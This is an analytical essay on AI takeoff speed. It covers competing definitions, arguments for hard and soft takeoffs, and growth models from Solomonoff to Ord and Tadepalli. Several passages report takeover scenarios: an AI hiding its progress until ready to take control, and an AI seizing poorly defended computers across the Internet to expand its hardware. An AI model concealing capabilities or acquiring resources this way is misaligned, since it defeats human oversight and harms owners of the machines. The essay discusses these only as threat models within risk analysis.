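The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how much warning people get. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, one reader took the term to mean an explosion without warning, but pointed out that people might have years or decades of notice if the explosion has to wait until an AI can rewrite a textbook on AI. Another reader thought people might fail to react even to a six-month takeoff, because the AI could hide until it was ready to take control.

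A hard takeoff doesn't have to be local either. In 1998, Vinge's favourite bet was a very hard takeoff in processors scattered through the everyday world, a scenario the wiki's definition excludes.

On human control, *Creating Friendly AI* describes systems that are "Singularity-safed", meaning that the start of a hard takeoff would not automatically be a catastrophe. A mature AI might have good enough goals to work out the rest for itself. A young one might have a firm instruction to slow down and ask for directions. Even a primitive self-improving program could save its state and halt if its progress suddenly sped up. Only the mature AI would go through a hard takeoff safely, because the other two safeguards stop it.

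The traits grouped together in these definitions can fit a realistic case badly. For example, several laboratories might take eight months to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, after everyone in the field had expected it.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, 1998 | Between a spike and a swell | Too slow for one, too quick for the other |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Not hard, and no other name | Longer than days |
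| Vinge, 2005 | Not hard, and soft only at a stretch | Visible in advance, but shorter than "years" |
| LessWrong Wiki | Hard by duration only | Months long, but neither local nor abrupt |
| Sarma, 2017 | Soft | "Many months" |
| CeSIA | Not fast | Longer than days |
| *What are the differences between a singularity* | Unclear | Depends on what the reader finds sudden |

Two people who agree completely about such a future could therefore disagree about whether to expect a hard takeoff. The case is plausible, since competing companies already reach similar results at about the same time, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Stating the four properties separately is clearer.

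### Arguments for a hard takeoff

A self-improving AI improves the software that makes the improvements, whereas people improve technology with brains that stay much the same. In *Hard Takeoff*, part of his blog debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond instead of spending them. He expected the process either to stop, because each improvement failed to yield another, or to explode. He thought a takeoff at a pace comfortable for people would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He expected the real explosion once an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, similarly expected rapid cycles of improvement once AIs were better at AI design than the team that had built them. She considered the range of slower scenarios comparatively small,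 though not negligible.

A commenter on the 2008 post found a gap in the keyhole argument. Reinvested returns grow exponentially at any rate of interest, so the equation doesn't show whether growth will be fast or slow. The feedback loop is a reason to expect acceleration, but predicting a takeoff within days also requires an estimate of the rate. Yudkowsky declined to estimate it because he thought sudden jumps and bottlenecks would make any quantitative model fail. Another commenter replied that an AI would at first improve on human timescales, because people would do all the early work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and that it would rely on them for parts even after that.

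The argument also depends on the assumption that a mind is mostly code. One reader suspected that a working AI's code would be fairly small and already well optimised, and that its mind would be a vast network of learned numbers that the AI could hardly understand or reorganise. This describes today's language models well. Someone replied that an AI able to write a better AI doesn't need to understand itself. That is also true, but the better AI still has to be trained, which takes time and hardware.

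In 1996, Hanson had questioned a different premise, that the pace of computer progress depends strongly on the intelligence of researchers. If it did, he argued, companies would pay a much higher premium for the cleverest ones. He thought good ideas were plentiful and most of the expense lay in the drudgery of trying them out. He expected uploads and AIs to raise the growth rate without a sudden burst of growth. The premium has since appeared, at least in AI, where companies competing for a small number of researchers in 2025 offered pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars. His point about drudgery has held up better, because those researchers still need enormous amounts of computing to test their ideas.

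The roboticist J. Storrs Hall added that an AI would have to earn a living, and so could invest only a small share of its resources in improving itself. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, which reports his argument, finds many of his points unconvincing but generally agrees with the spirit of his conclusions. An AI would not face this limit while rich investors were willing to fund it at a loss.

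**Spare hardware.** Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already thought of. The AI then took over poorly defended computers across the Internet or rented a larger cluster. With ten thousand times as much computing power, it might improve itself only ten times as fast, but that would cut fifty years to five. Every later improvement would also run on all the new hardware and be more likely to lead to another. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the reaction sustains itself.

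*Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, objects that such reserves can be used only once and have probably been used already. The size of current training clusters supports this. For a model trained on 100,000 leading chips, a ten-thousandfold increase in hardware would require a billion chips, far more than anyone has made. But part of the argument still holds, because running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. A developer can therefore use a training cluster to run a very large number of copies at once.

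**The narrow range of human ability.** Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and have similar brain anatomy, but only humans build computers. This suggests that a few final changes to a design can have enormous effects, so an AI might go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. Yudkowsky said that the evidence supports this only "lightly". The human and chimpanzee lines separated long enough ago for many complex changes to accumulate, and machines built by programmers may develop quite differently.

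The comparison also overstates the brain's role, because it includes what many generations of people achieved together. A human raised without language or tools would not look nearly so far ahead of a chimpanzee. In practice, AI has passed the human range one skill at a time, beating the world chess champion in 1997 and reaching the level of the best school mathematicians in 2025. Progress through the human range could be quick in each skill without there being a single sudden takeoff.

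### Arguments for a soft takeoff

The LessWrong Wiki suggests that a takeoff could be soft because the learning algorithm needs more computing power than the available hardware can provide. New chip factories take years to build, so an AI that needed much more hardware would have to wait for people to make it. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to overcome this limit. He thought minds about five times as intelligent as humans would solve the remaining research problems, build molecular computers and rapidly reach billions of times human intelligence. One of his listed assumptions was a technology that could manufacture massive computing power in a short time. Nobody has such a technology, though a superintelligence might invent one. A present-day argument for a hard takeoff therefore has to rely mainly on better software for existing machines, and nobody knows how much improvement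 that allows.

Some knowledge comes only from experiments, which run in real time however fast an AI thinks. A commenter in 2008 gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. An AI can read everything physicists have published, but it must build and run equipment to test a new theory. Defenders of the hard takeoff replied that people greatly overestimate how much observation a good reasoner needs, and Yudkowsky thought humans made poor use of the data they already had.

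The answer differs by subject, and AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, but a large training run can still take months, and even better ideas have to be tested at scale.

Sandberg argued in 1996 that people would build subhuman and human-level minds before superhuman ones. By the time a superintelligence arrived, many other capable minds would exist and society would have learned about the dangers. He made an exception for very fast, uncontrolled growth, so he partly assumed the slow pace he was arguing for. Clemmensen still thought it more likely that an experimenter working with a computer would rapidly improve the combination of the two.

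In 1998 Clemmensen traced the dispute to whether a technique for raising intelligence would raise it enough to find the next such technique quickly. The spike requires this. In the swell, each advance helps only a little, and a separate laboratory full of specialists has to solve the next problem. He admitted that the historical evidence favoured the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all extended human intelligence without setting off a spike. Believers in the spike could reply only that it would happen just once, so the lack of one so far proves little.

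Recent history also supports Sandberg's view of the order of events. Developers have released a series of steadily more capable models. AI can't yet do all of AI research, but Davidson estimates that it already makes that research about twice as fast. This makes a takeoff with no precursors much less plausible, though it doesn't rule out a very fast final stage.

If enhanced people reach superhuman intelligence first, the takeoff should be slower. Yudkowsky wrote that the surgical methods he had studied would need years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be effective. This did not change his forecast, because he expected AI to arrive first. Jones suggested that a misguided lesser AI might try to halt or reverse the progress of a better one, like a machine Luddite. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real one.

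### Whether a soft takeoff is safer

In his 2005 notes, Vinge called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing". He thought it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social change, with any early signs like those before an avalanche or an earthquake. It might be a side effect of an innocent experiment, an accidental marketing success or the chaotic climax of an arms race. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff, which was partly why he recommended intelligence amplification. In 1998, though, he had warned that amplification could itself become explosive, so it would not guarantee a slow transition.

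The LessWrong Wiki reports wide agreement that a hard takeoff should be avoided, and that Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all considered a soft one safer and easier to engineer. In his notes, Vinge argues that it would be safer, but not that it would be easier. Yudkowsky, by contrast, hoped in 2001 that the projects closest to a hard takeoff would be the ones deliberately trying for it, because he expected them to take more care over the AI's goals.

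Sarma challenged the preference for a slow takeoff, arguing that takeoff speed measures how quickly the machines' intelligence changes and that the world need not change at the same rate. The comparison with an explosion misleads people into picturing immediate upheaval. A superintelligence with sound goals would act with more information, insight and skill than a system only slightly better than people. Sarma concluded that if designers get the first systems right, a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because the world would spend less time under the control of less capable machines.

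Sarma accepts that a soft takeoff may give people opportunities to intervene if the first systems have serious flaws. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first design is sound. If a hard takeoff leaves no time to correct a mistake, the chance of a good outcome is also 70%. If a soft takeoff gives people a 50% chance of finding and repairing a flaw, the chance of a good outcome rises to 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5). Sarma's preference for a hard takeoff is right only if the slow transition does enough harm to cancel that gain, or if the first design is almost certain to be sound. CeSIA's textbook still makes a similar case for a slow takeoff, that it gives people time to adjust their safety methods and coordinate.

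The extra time helps only if people can see what is happening and respond. Six months of hidden progress would protect them little more than six days would, while a very short takeoff they had expected for a decade would at least have left them time to prepare. Economic growth may not come early enough to alert them. A commenter on the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* doubts that enormous growth would precede very superhuman AI if better software alone drove a near-term takeoff and developers did not deliberately slow down.

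## The growth equations behind fast and slow takeoffs

Whether a takeoff lasts days or decades depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. Several writers tried to calculate this with models that involve little more than school algebra.

### The series that adds up to four years

In November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that computing power would go to infinity four years after machines matched human computer researchers. He started from the observation that researchers double the speed of computers every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs, each doubling also makes them twice as fast. They get through the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. The total time is

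2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum is finite because each step takes half of the remaining time. After 10 doublings, the machines are about 1,000 times as fast as at first, and a day and a half remains. After 20, they are a million times as fast, and two minutes remain.

But a new generation of computers takes some time to build, however fast its designers think. Suppose no step can take less than three months.

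| Doublings | Speed | Months elapsed, no minimum step | Months elapsed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 times | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 times | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 times | 46.5 | 48 |
| 8 | 256 times | 47.8 | 57 |
| 20 | About a million times | 48, less two minutes | 93 |

With the minimum, every step from the fourth onwards takes three months. Speed reaches 16 times the original after 45 months and 256 times after 57, and keeps multiplying by 16 every year. This growth is exponential, so it never reaches infinity, but it is far faster than Moore's law.

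Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar argument eleven years before Yudkowsky. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) links the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, to the computing power that a dollar buys. A larger community lowers the price of computing faster, and cheaper computers let the community add more machines. If yearly spending would at first buy machines equal to the whole human community, the combined community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years, so money affects the date much less than one might expect. (Solving the equation exactly gives about 0.1 years less in each case.)

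Solomonoff guessed that the hardware for one human-level machine cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve every four years. Ten thousand machines, enough to match the human community, would then cost about $100 million in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, his equations reach infinity about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

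The philosopher Chalmers (2010) called this a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. The machines gain only speed, so they are superhuman in Vinge's weak sense.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also wanted a better argument for the claim that computer power would double with every two years of work, counted in time as the machines experience it. He had already pointed out that improvement might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each further improvement.

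His objection changes the length of each step in the series. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the steps last 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, adding up to 8 years. If each takes twice as much work, every step lasts two years and growth is exponential. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the steps get longer and progress slows. Yudkowsky claimed that a self-accelerating Moore's law could keep ahead of any task, however hard it became, but this fails if improving computers itself gets harder too quickly.

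He later gave a reason to doubt that faster computers help researchers much while those researchers are still human. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, and thought it would be a mistake to expect it to fall to its 1998 pace.

The series also needs a starting date. *Nanotechnology*, a message in the Extropians archive, put the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, and the series adds another three years, so the predicted date for the Singularity was about 2025. By then the largest AI clusters exceeded the brain estimate about a thousandfold, but people still did most of the research that the series assumes computers will do. Hanson's distinction between computer power and smartness explains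 why the prediction failed.

### One exponent

Most growth models of this kind use some version of the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of technology or intelligence, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how much a higher level helps with further progress. Doubling A multiplies its rate of increase by 2^r, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

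- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0.5 it takes 41% longer.
- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.
- If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. At r = 2 each takes half as long, as in Yudkowsky's series.

When k is 1 per year and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after 1/(r − 1) years, which is 5 years at r = 1.2 and 2 years at r = 1.5.

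| r | A after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 4 years | After 4.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 55 | 134 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 11 | 3,125 | 312 million |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | Past infinity | Past infinity |

The four curves are close together after a year, so a short run of data is poor evidence about which one the world is following. An exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee that the curve reaches infinity soon, since at r = 1.01 that takes 100 years.

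Some economists rule out exponents above 1 from the start. Sandberg cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who count a growth path as plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg objects that a model needs to fit only for a while. Exponential growth can't continue forever either, but nobody rejects exponential models for that reason.

### Population, knowledge and copied minds

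In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer applied this kind of feedback to a million years of human history. He assumed that more people have more ideas, that new technology builds on old, and that population always rises to the limit that technology can feed. Better technology then supports more people, who improve it faster. In his model, population grows at a rate proportional to its square, so r = 2, and it reaches infinity at a definite date.

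For most of history, population did grow roughly this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve and put the date when it would reach infinity, Friday 13 November 2026, in the title of their paper. That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The curve stopped fitting in about 1970, as families in much of the world began to have fewer children even though there was more food. A feedback loop that has worked for thousands of years can therefore stop because of a change that nobody thought to model.

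In Moravec's 1999 model, computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge. If people do the research unaided, knowledge grows at a constant rate, so computer speed follows Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and both become infinite at a definite date. When Moravec added human and computer effort together, growth followed Moore's law for a long time and turned sharply upwards only near the end. He considered the exponential relationship far too optimistic, but several weaker relationships also led to infinity.

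In Kurzweil's 2001 model, knowledge grows in proportion both to itself and to the resources available for computing, which grow exponentially on their own. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but knowledge never becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg asks why these resources should grow independently of knowledge, since a more knowledgeable society would presumably be richer. If knowledge increases the resources at all, the model again predicts infinite knowledge in a finite time.

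In a later discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil defended a rule in which a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. In his example, a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value is proportional to the number of users times that logarithm. With a proportionality constant of 1 and natural logarithms, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, and remains finite at every later date.

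In Hanson's 1998 model of an economy with machine intelligence, growth stays exponential, but with a larger k. Human workers take about twenty years to grow up, whereas a factory can produce machine workers as fast as customers want them. Once machines can replace people instead of just helping them, the economy's growth rate rises at least tenfold, and output doubles in months instead of years. The change could take only a few years, and wages would fall along with the price of computers.

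Hanson also modelled the history of world output as three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. This model fitted the data better than a single hyperbola. Growth became 140 to 250 times faster with each new period. After another jump of that size, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

| Model | What feeds back | Form of growth |
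|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines join the researchers who make computers cheaper | About r = 2, infinite in finite time |
| Kremer, 1993 | Technology feeds more inventors | r = 2, infinite in finite time |
| Hanson, 1998 | Machines replace workers | r = 1 with a larger k |
| Moravec, 1999 | Faster computers add to knowledge | Steeper than any fixed r, infinite in finite time |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Knowledge builds on itself while resources grow separately | r = 1 with k rising, always finite |

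### Generation time

Most of these equations assume that an improvement starts to help with the next one immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how much depends on this assumption.

Ord first replaces kA^r with a general rule f(A) for how fast A rises. A small gain in A takes a time equal to the gain divided by f(A), and adding up these times as A rises to infinity gives the total time (in calculus, the integral of 1/f(A)). A reaches infinity at a definite date if this total is finite, which Ord calls singular growth, and never reaches it otherwise.

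If A grows at Kurzweil's rate of A log A, growth is faster than exponential but A never becomes infinite, whereas a rate of A(log A)² makes it infinite in finite time. Models that use only powers of A leave out faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite, because every r above 1 leads to infinity. The gap between exponential and singular growth is very narrow in smooth equations, so Ord would have treated it as a footnote if feedback really were smooth.

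However, an AI cannot help to design its successor's successor until the successor exists. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this loop the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. With r = 2, k = 1 and A starting at 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity after one year. If the improvements instead arrive once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in the fifth year. Every value is still finite, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

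Singular growth requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. It also requires the improvements to add up to more than any fixed limit. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite and there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and an improvement of only 1/n in the nth generation is enough.

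Moravec had come close to this result by 2003. He found that his model reached infinity if the nth generation of machines was faster by a factor of n², but not if the factor was only n.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI might need only seconds to rewrite the software around it, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He sketches a course in which growth begins at the human pace and accelerates as automation shortens each generation. Once generations can't get shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as A nears some ceiling. The three-month minimum in the series above produces the middle part of this course.

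Rising growth rates therefore don't imply that AI's capabilities will become infinite on some date. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, its capabilities would grow faster than exponentially but remain finite on every date. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future curve. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

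None of this makes fast progress safe. As Ord points out, AI that simply made research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli asks whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Earlier models treated all research labour as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could together outdo one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

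An explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up progress. When AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same computers have to cover more tasks without supplying any more labour.

Tadepalli measures both kinds of progress as returns. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The capability return counts doublings of the limit that the remaining human tasks place on research output. Both must be above 1. (These returns are not the exponent r in the growth equation, although a return above 1 implies an r above 1.)

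To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli pools four measures of how quickly the computing needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. By the pooled estimate, efficiency grew about 2.5 times a year, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

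The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. He calculates from human completion times on 96 tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45, but it is less certain than it looks because it depends on how common very long tasks are, and only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours.

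Tadepalli compares the efficiency return with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Tom Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Four measures of efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
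| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models lies entirely above 1. The capability return is also uncertain, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input. No draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

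A return just above 1 would produce a very slow explosion. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 makes each doubling of cumulative research about 5% shorter than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about eight years, and research would become infinite after 21 years. With a return of 0.93, each doubling would be about 5% longer than the last, and ten would take twelve and a half years. In either case, growth would look roughly exponential for a decade. Yudkowsky's keyhole, the narrow range of returns that gives a comfortable pace, is therefore wider than he suggested.

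The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Including other missing factors might make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never takes over all of the research, and an AI with better judgement than any human about what to study counts only as more efficient. The model also has no generation time, meaning no delay between one generation of AI and the next. Tadepalli finds that every explosion in the model becomes infinite in finite time, but Ord's argument implies that this result comes from using smooth equations.

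### Hard takeoff and the units of intelligence

For a hard takeoff from human level to superintelligence within Vinge's 100 hours, an AI would have to either produce successors within hours or cover the whole distance in a single generation. The equations allow both, but large training runs take months, so generations lasting only hours would have to come from improvements that need no new run, and Ord expects most of those to run out early. Covering the distance in one generation would require a far larger jump between successive models than any so far.

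The equations can be used to calculate how long a takeoff would last only if human level and superintelligence are assigned values of A. For example, when r = 1.5, the curve reaches infinity in two years. If human level is 1 and superintelligence is 100, the takeoff lasts about 1.8 years. If human level is 31,000, all growth beyond that level happens in the last 100 hours. The same curve can therefore describe a fairly soft takeoff or a hard one, depending on where human level lies.

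Nobody has agreed on units for such a scale. The problem came up in the 1996 exchange, when Eugene Leitl denied that his computers were becoming more useful as they became more powerful. He said an old home computer had started in about a second and let him program at once, while his new one needed layers of software before he could start on a problem.

Whether computers' progress at chess shows diminishing returns depends on how it is measured. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, observed that computers' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while their computing power grew exponentially, which suggests diminishing returns on that scale. But Ord explains that Elo is logarithmic. A player 100 points ahead can expect to win about 64% of the time, and each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about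 1.8, so the same progress is exponential when measured by odds. Returns to scientific investment also depend on what is counted. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of investment, although second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it.

The exponent also depends on the measure used. If A grows with r = 1.5, then A² grows with r = 1.25, and log A can grow linearly while A grows exponentially. Two measures reach infinity on the same date, as long as they rise without limit together. The choice of measure therefore affects whether growth is faster than exponential more than it affects whether growth is singular.

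Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. As an AI's reliability rises to 100%, the average time between its errors becomes infinite, but it may be reliable only at a narrow set of tasks. Ord gives the same warning about METR's task lengths, the measure behind Tadepalli's capability return. A model that completed every task of the kind METR uses would have an infinite score, but it might still lack creativity or learn much more slowly than a person. In 1996, Yudkowsky derived an infinity from a doubling time. He later wrote a long report on the returns to reinvested intelligence and called the subject an open problem.

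## How takeoff speed is defined and argued about now

To say how long a takeoff lasts, a writer has to say when it starts, when it ends and what changes in between. Vinge's 2005 notes gave durations for hard and soft takeoffs but little else. Definitions since 2014 specify more of these details, and some replace duration with something an economist or engineer could check. The debate has also narrowed, mostly to whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own development, and by how much.

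### Definitions since 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides takeoffs into three classes by the time they take to get from human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", a system far more capable than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Vinge's soft takeoff is only moderate on this scale. An eight-month transition, which fitted neither of Vinge's definitions, is also moderate, but a three-week one still has no class because it falls between fast and moderate.

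According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom also proposed that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If developers triple their effort but each improvement becomes three times as hard, the rate stays the same. Researchers can try to estimate these two quantities in advance from what companies spend on research and how much progress results, whereas Vinge's durations could only be measured afterwards.

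The end point of the takeoff is less useful, because an AI could match human engineers, or become able to stop anyone from deploying a rival, well before it outclassed all of humanity. Either event might matter more to people who worry about losing control.

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), Barrett and Baum kept the terms "hard" and "soft" but defined a hard takeoff as one too rapid for anyone to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one that allows significant intervention. In each, the AI could get more hardware, better hardware or better software, which makes six cases. They drew these as a fault tree, a diagram safety engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident.

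Vinge's distinction between hard and soft takeoff leaves out the cause, which determines where people could intervene. In a soft takeoff driven by better hardware, for example, people might control the AI's access to chip-making equipment. Better software offers no such obvious point of control. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, but others could add them to the diagram. A weakness is that "too rapid to intervene" depends on the people as well as the machine, so the same takeoff could be soft for a prepared government and hard for an unprepared one.

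In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes some 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely. He expects growth to build up gradually and then become extremely fast.

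Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an effect. The world should therefore already be changing rapidly when the better version arrives. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a major exception. He thought the comparison between humans and chimpanzees was a weak reason to expect a jump, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every AI useful.

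The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied this test to the past by looking for any period in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 come close, because output doubled in that time but had not doubled in the preceding 1,200 years. The case technically fails because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been a recovery.

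The test measures economic growth, which might not match the pace of AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily but is too small to affect total output until just before it transforms everything. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is 3%, 5%, 12% and 44% in the first four years, which compounds to 75%, short of a doubling. In the fifth year output more than doubles. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although the AI sector's growth rate never changed. The test could also be wrong in the opposite direction, since an AI could take control before it had much effect on output.

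Davidson instead measured what AI can do. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, his model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. The blog compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

These definitions can classify the same events differently. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond humanity in 18 months, mostly inside a few companies, while the world economy grows by 5% a year until the last few weeks and then doubles within a year.

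| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 2005 | Soft at a stretch | Longer than 100 hours, but hardly "years" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Moderate | Lasts months or years |
| Barrett and Baum, 2016 | Hard or soft | Depends on whether anyone could have intervened |
| Christiano, 2018 | Fast | No four-year doubling came first |
| Davidson | Outside his three-year measure | His three years end roughly at human level, where this case begins |

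### Whether AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent treatment. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is based on the pace of progress and sets no end point, so it doesn't require deciding what counts as superintelligence.

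They concentrate on software because its feedback is quicker. A developer can put an improved AI to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction. In their version of Good's feedback loop, better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then produces better AI.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run about 20 million AI researchers. They put the computers' output at about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day, and in one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on each research task of up to eight hours. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction, so the number could be as low as two million, still far more than the thousands of people that leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more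 to run than present models. It also counts each task as a day's work, although many research decisions depend on what someone learned over years.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent pace at which better software has been making training more efficient. Nine doublings then take

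4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result is sensitive to the returns. If each doubling took 93% as long as the last, the tenfold acceleration would take about five years instead of 17 months. The 17-month period also starts only once AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do.

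Chan and colleagues describe obstacles other than diminishing returns, including a shortage of computing power or data. They report that a software-driven explosion would be impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. After 2028, writing on the Internet will accumulate too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, though models can create their own training material where a computer can check the answers. Some research tasks may also resist automation.

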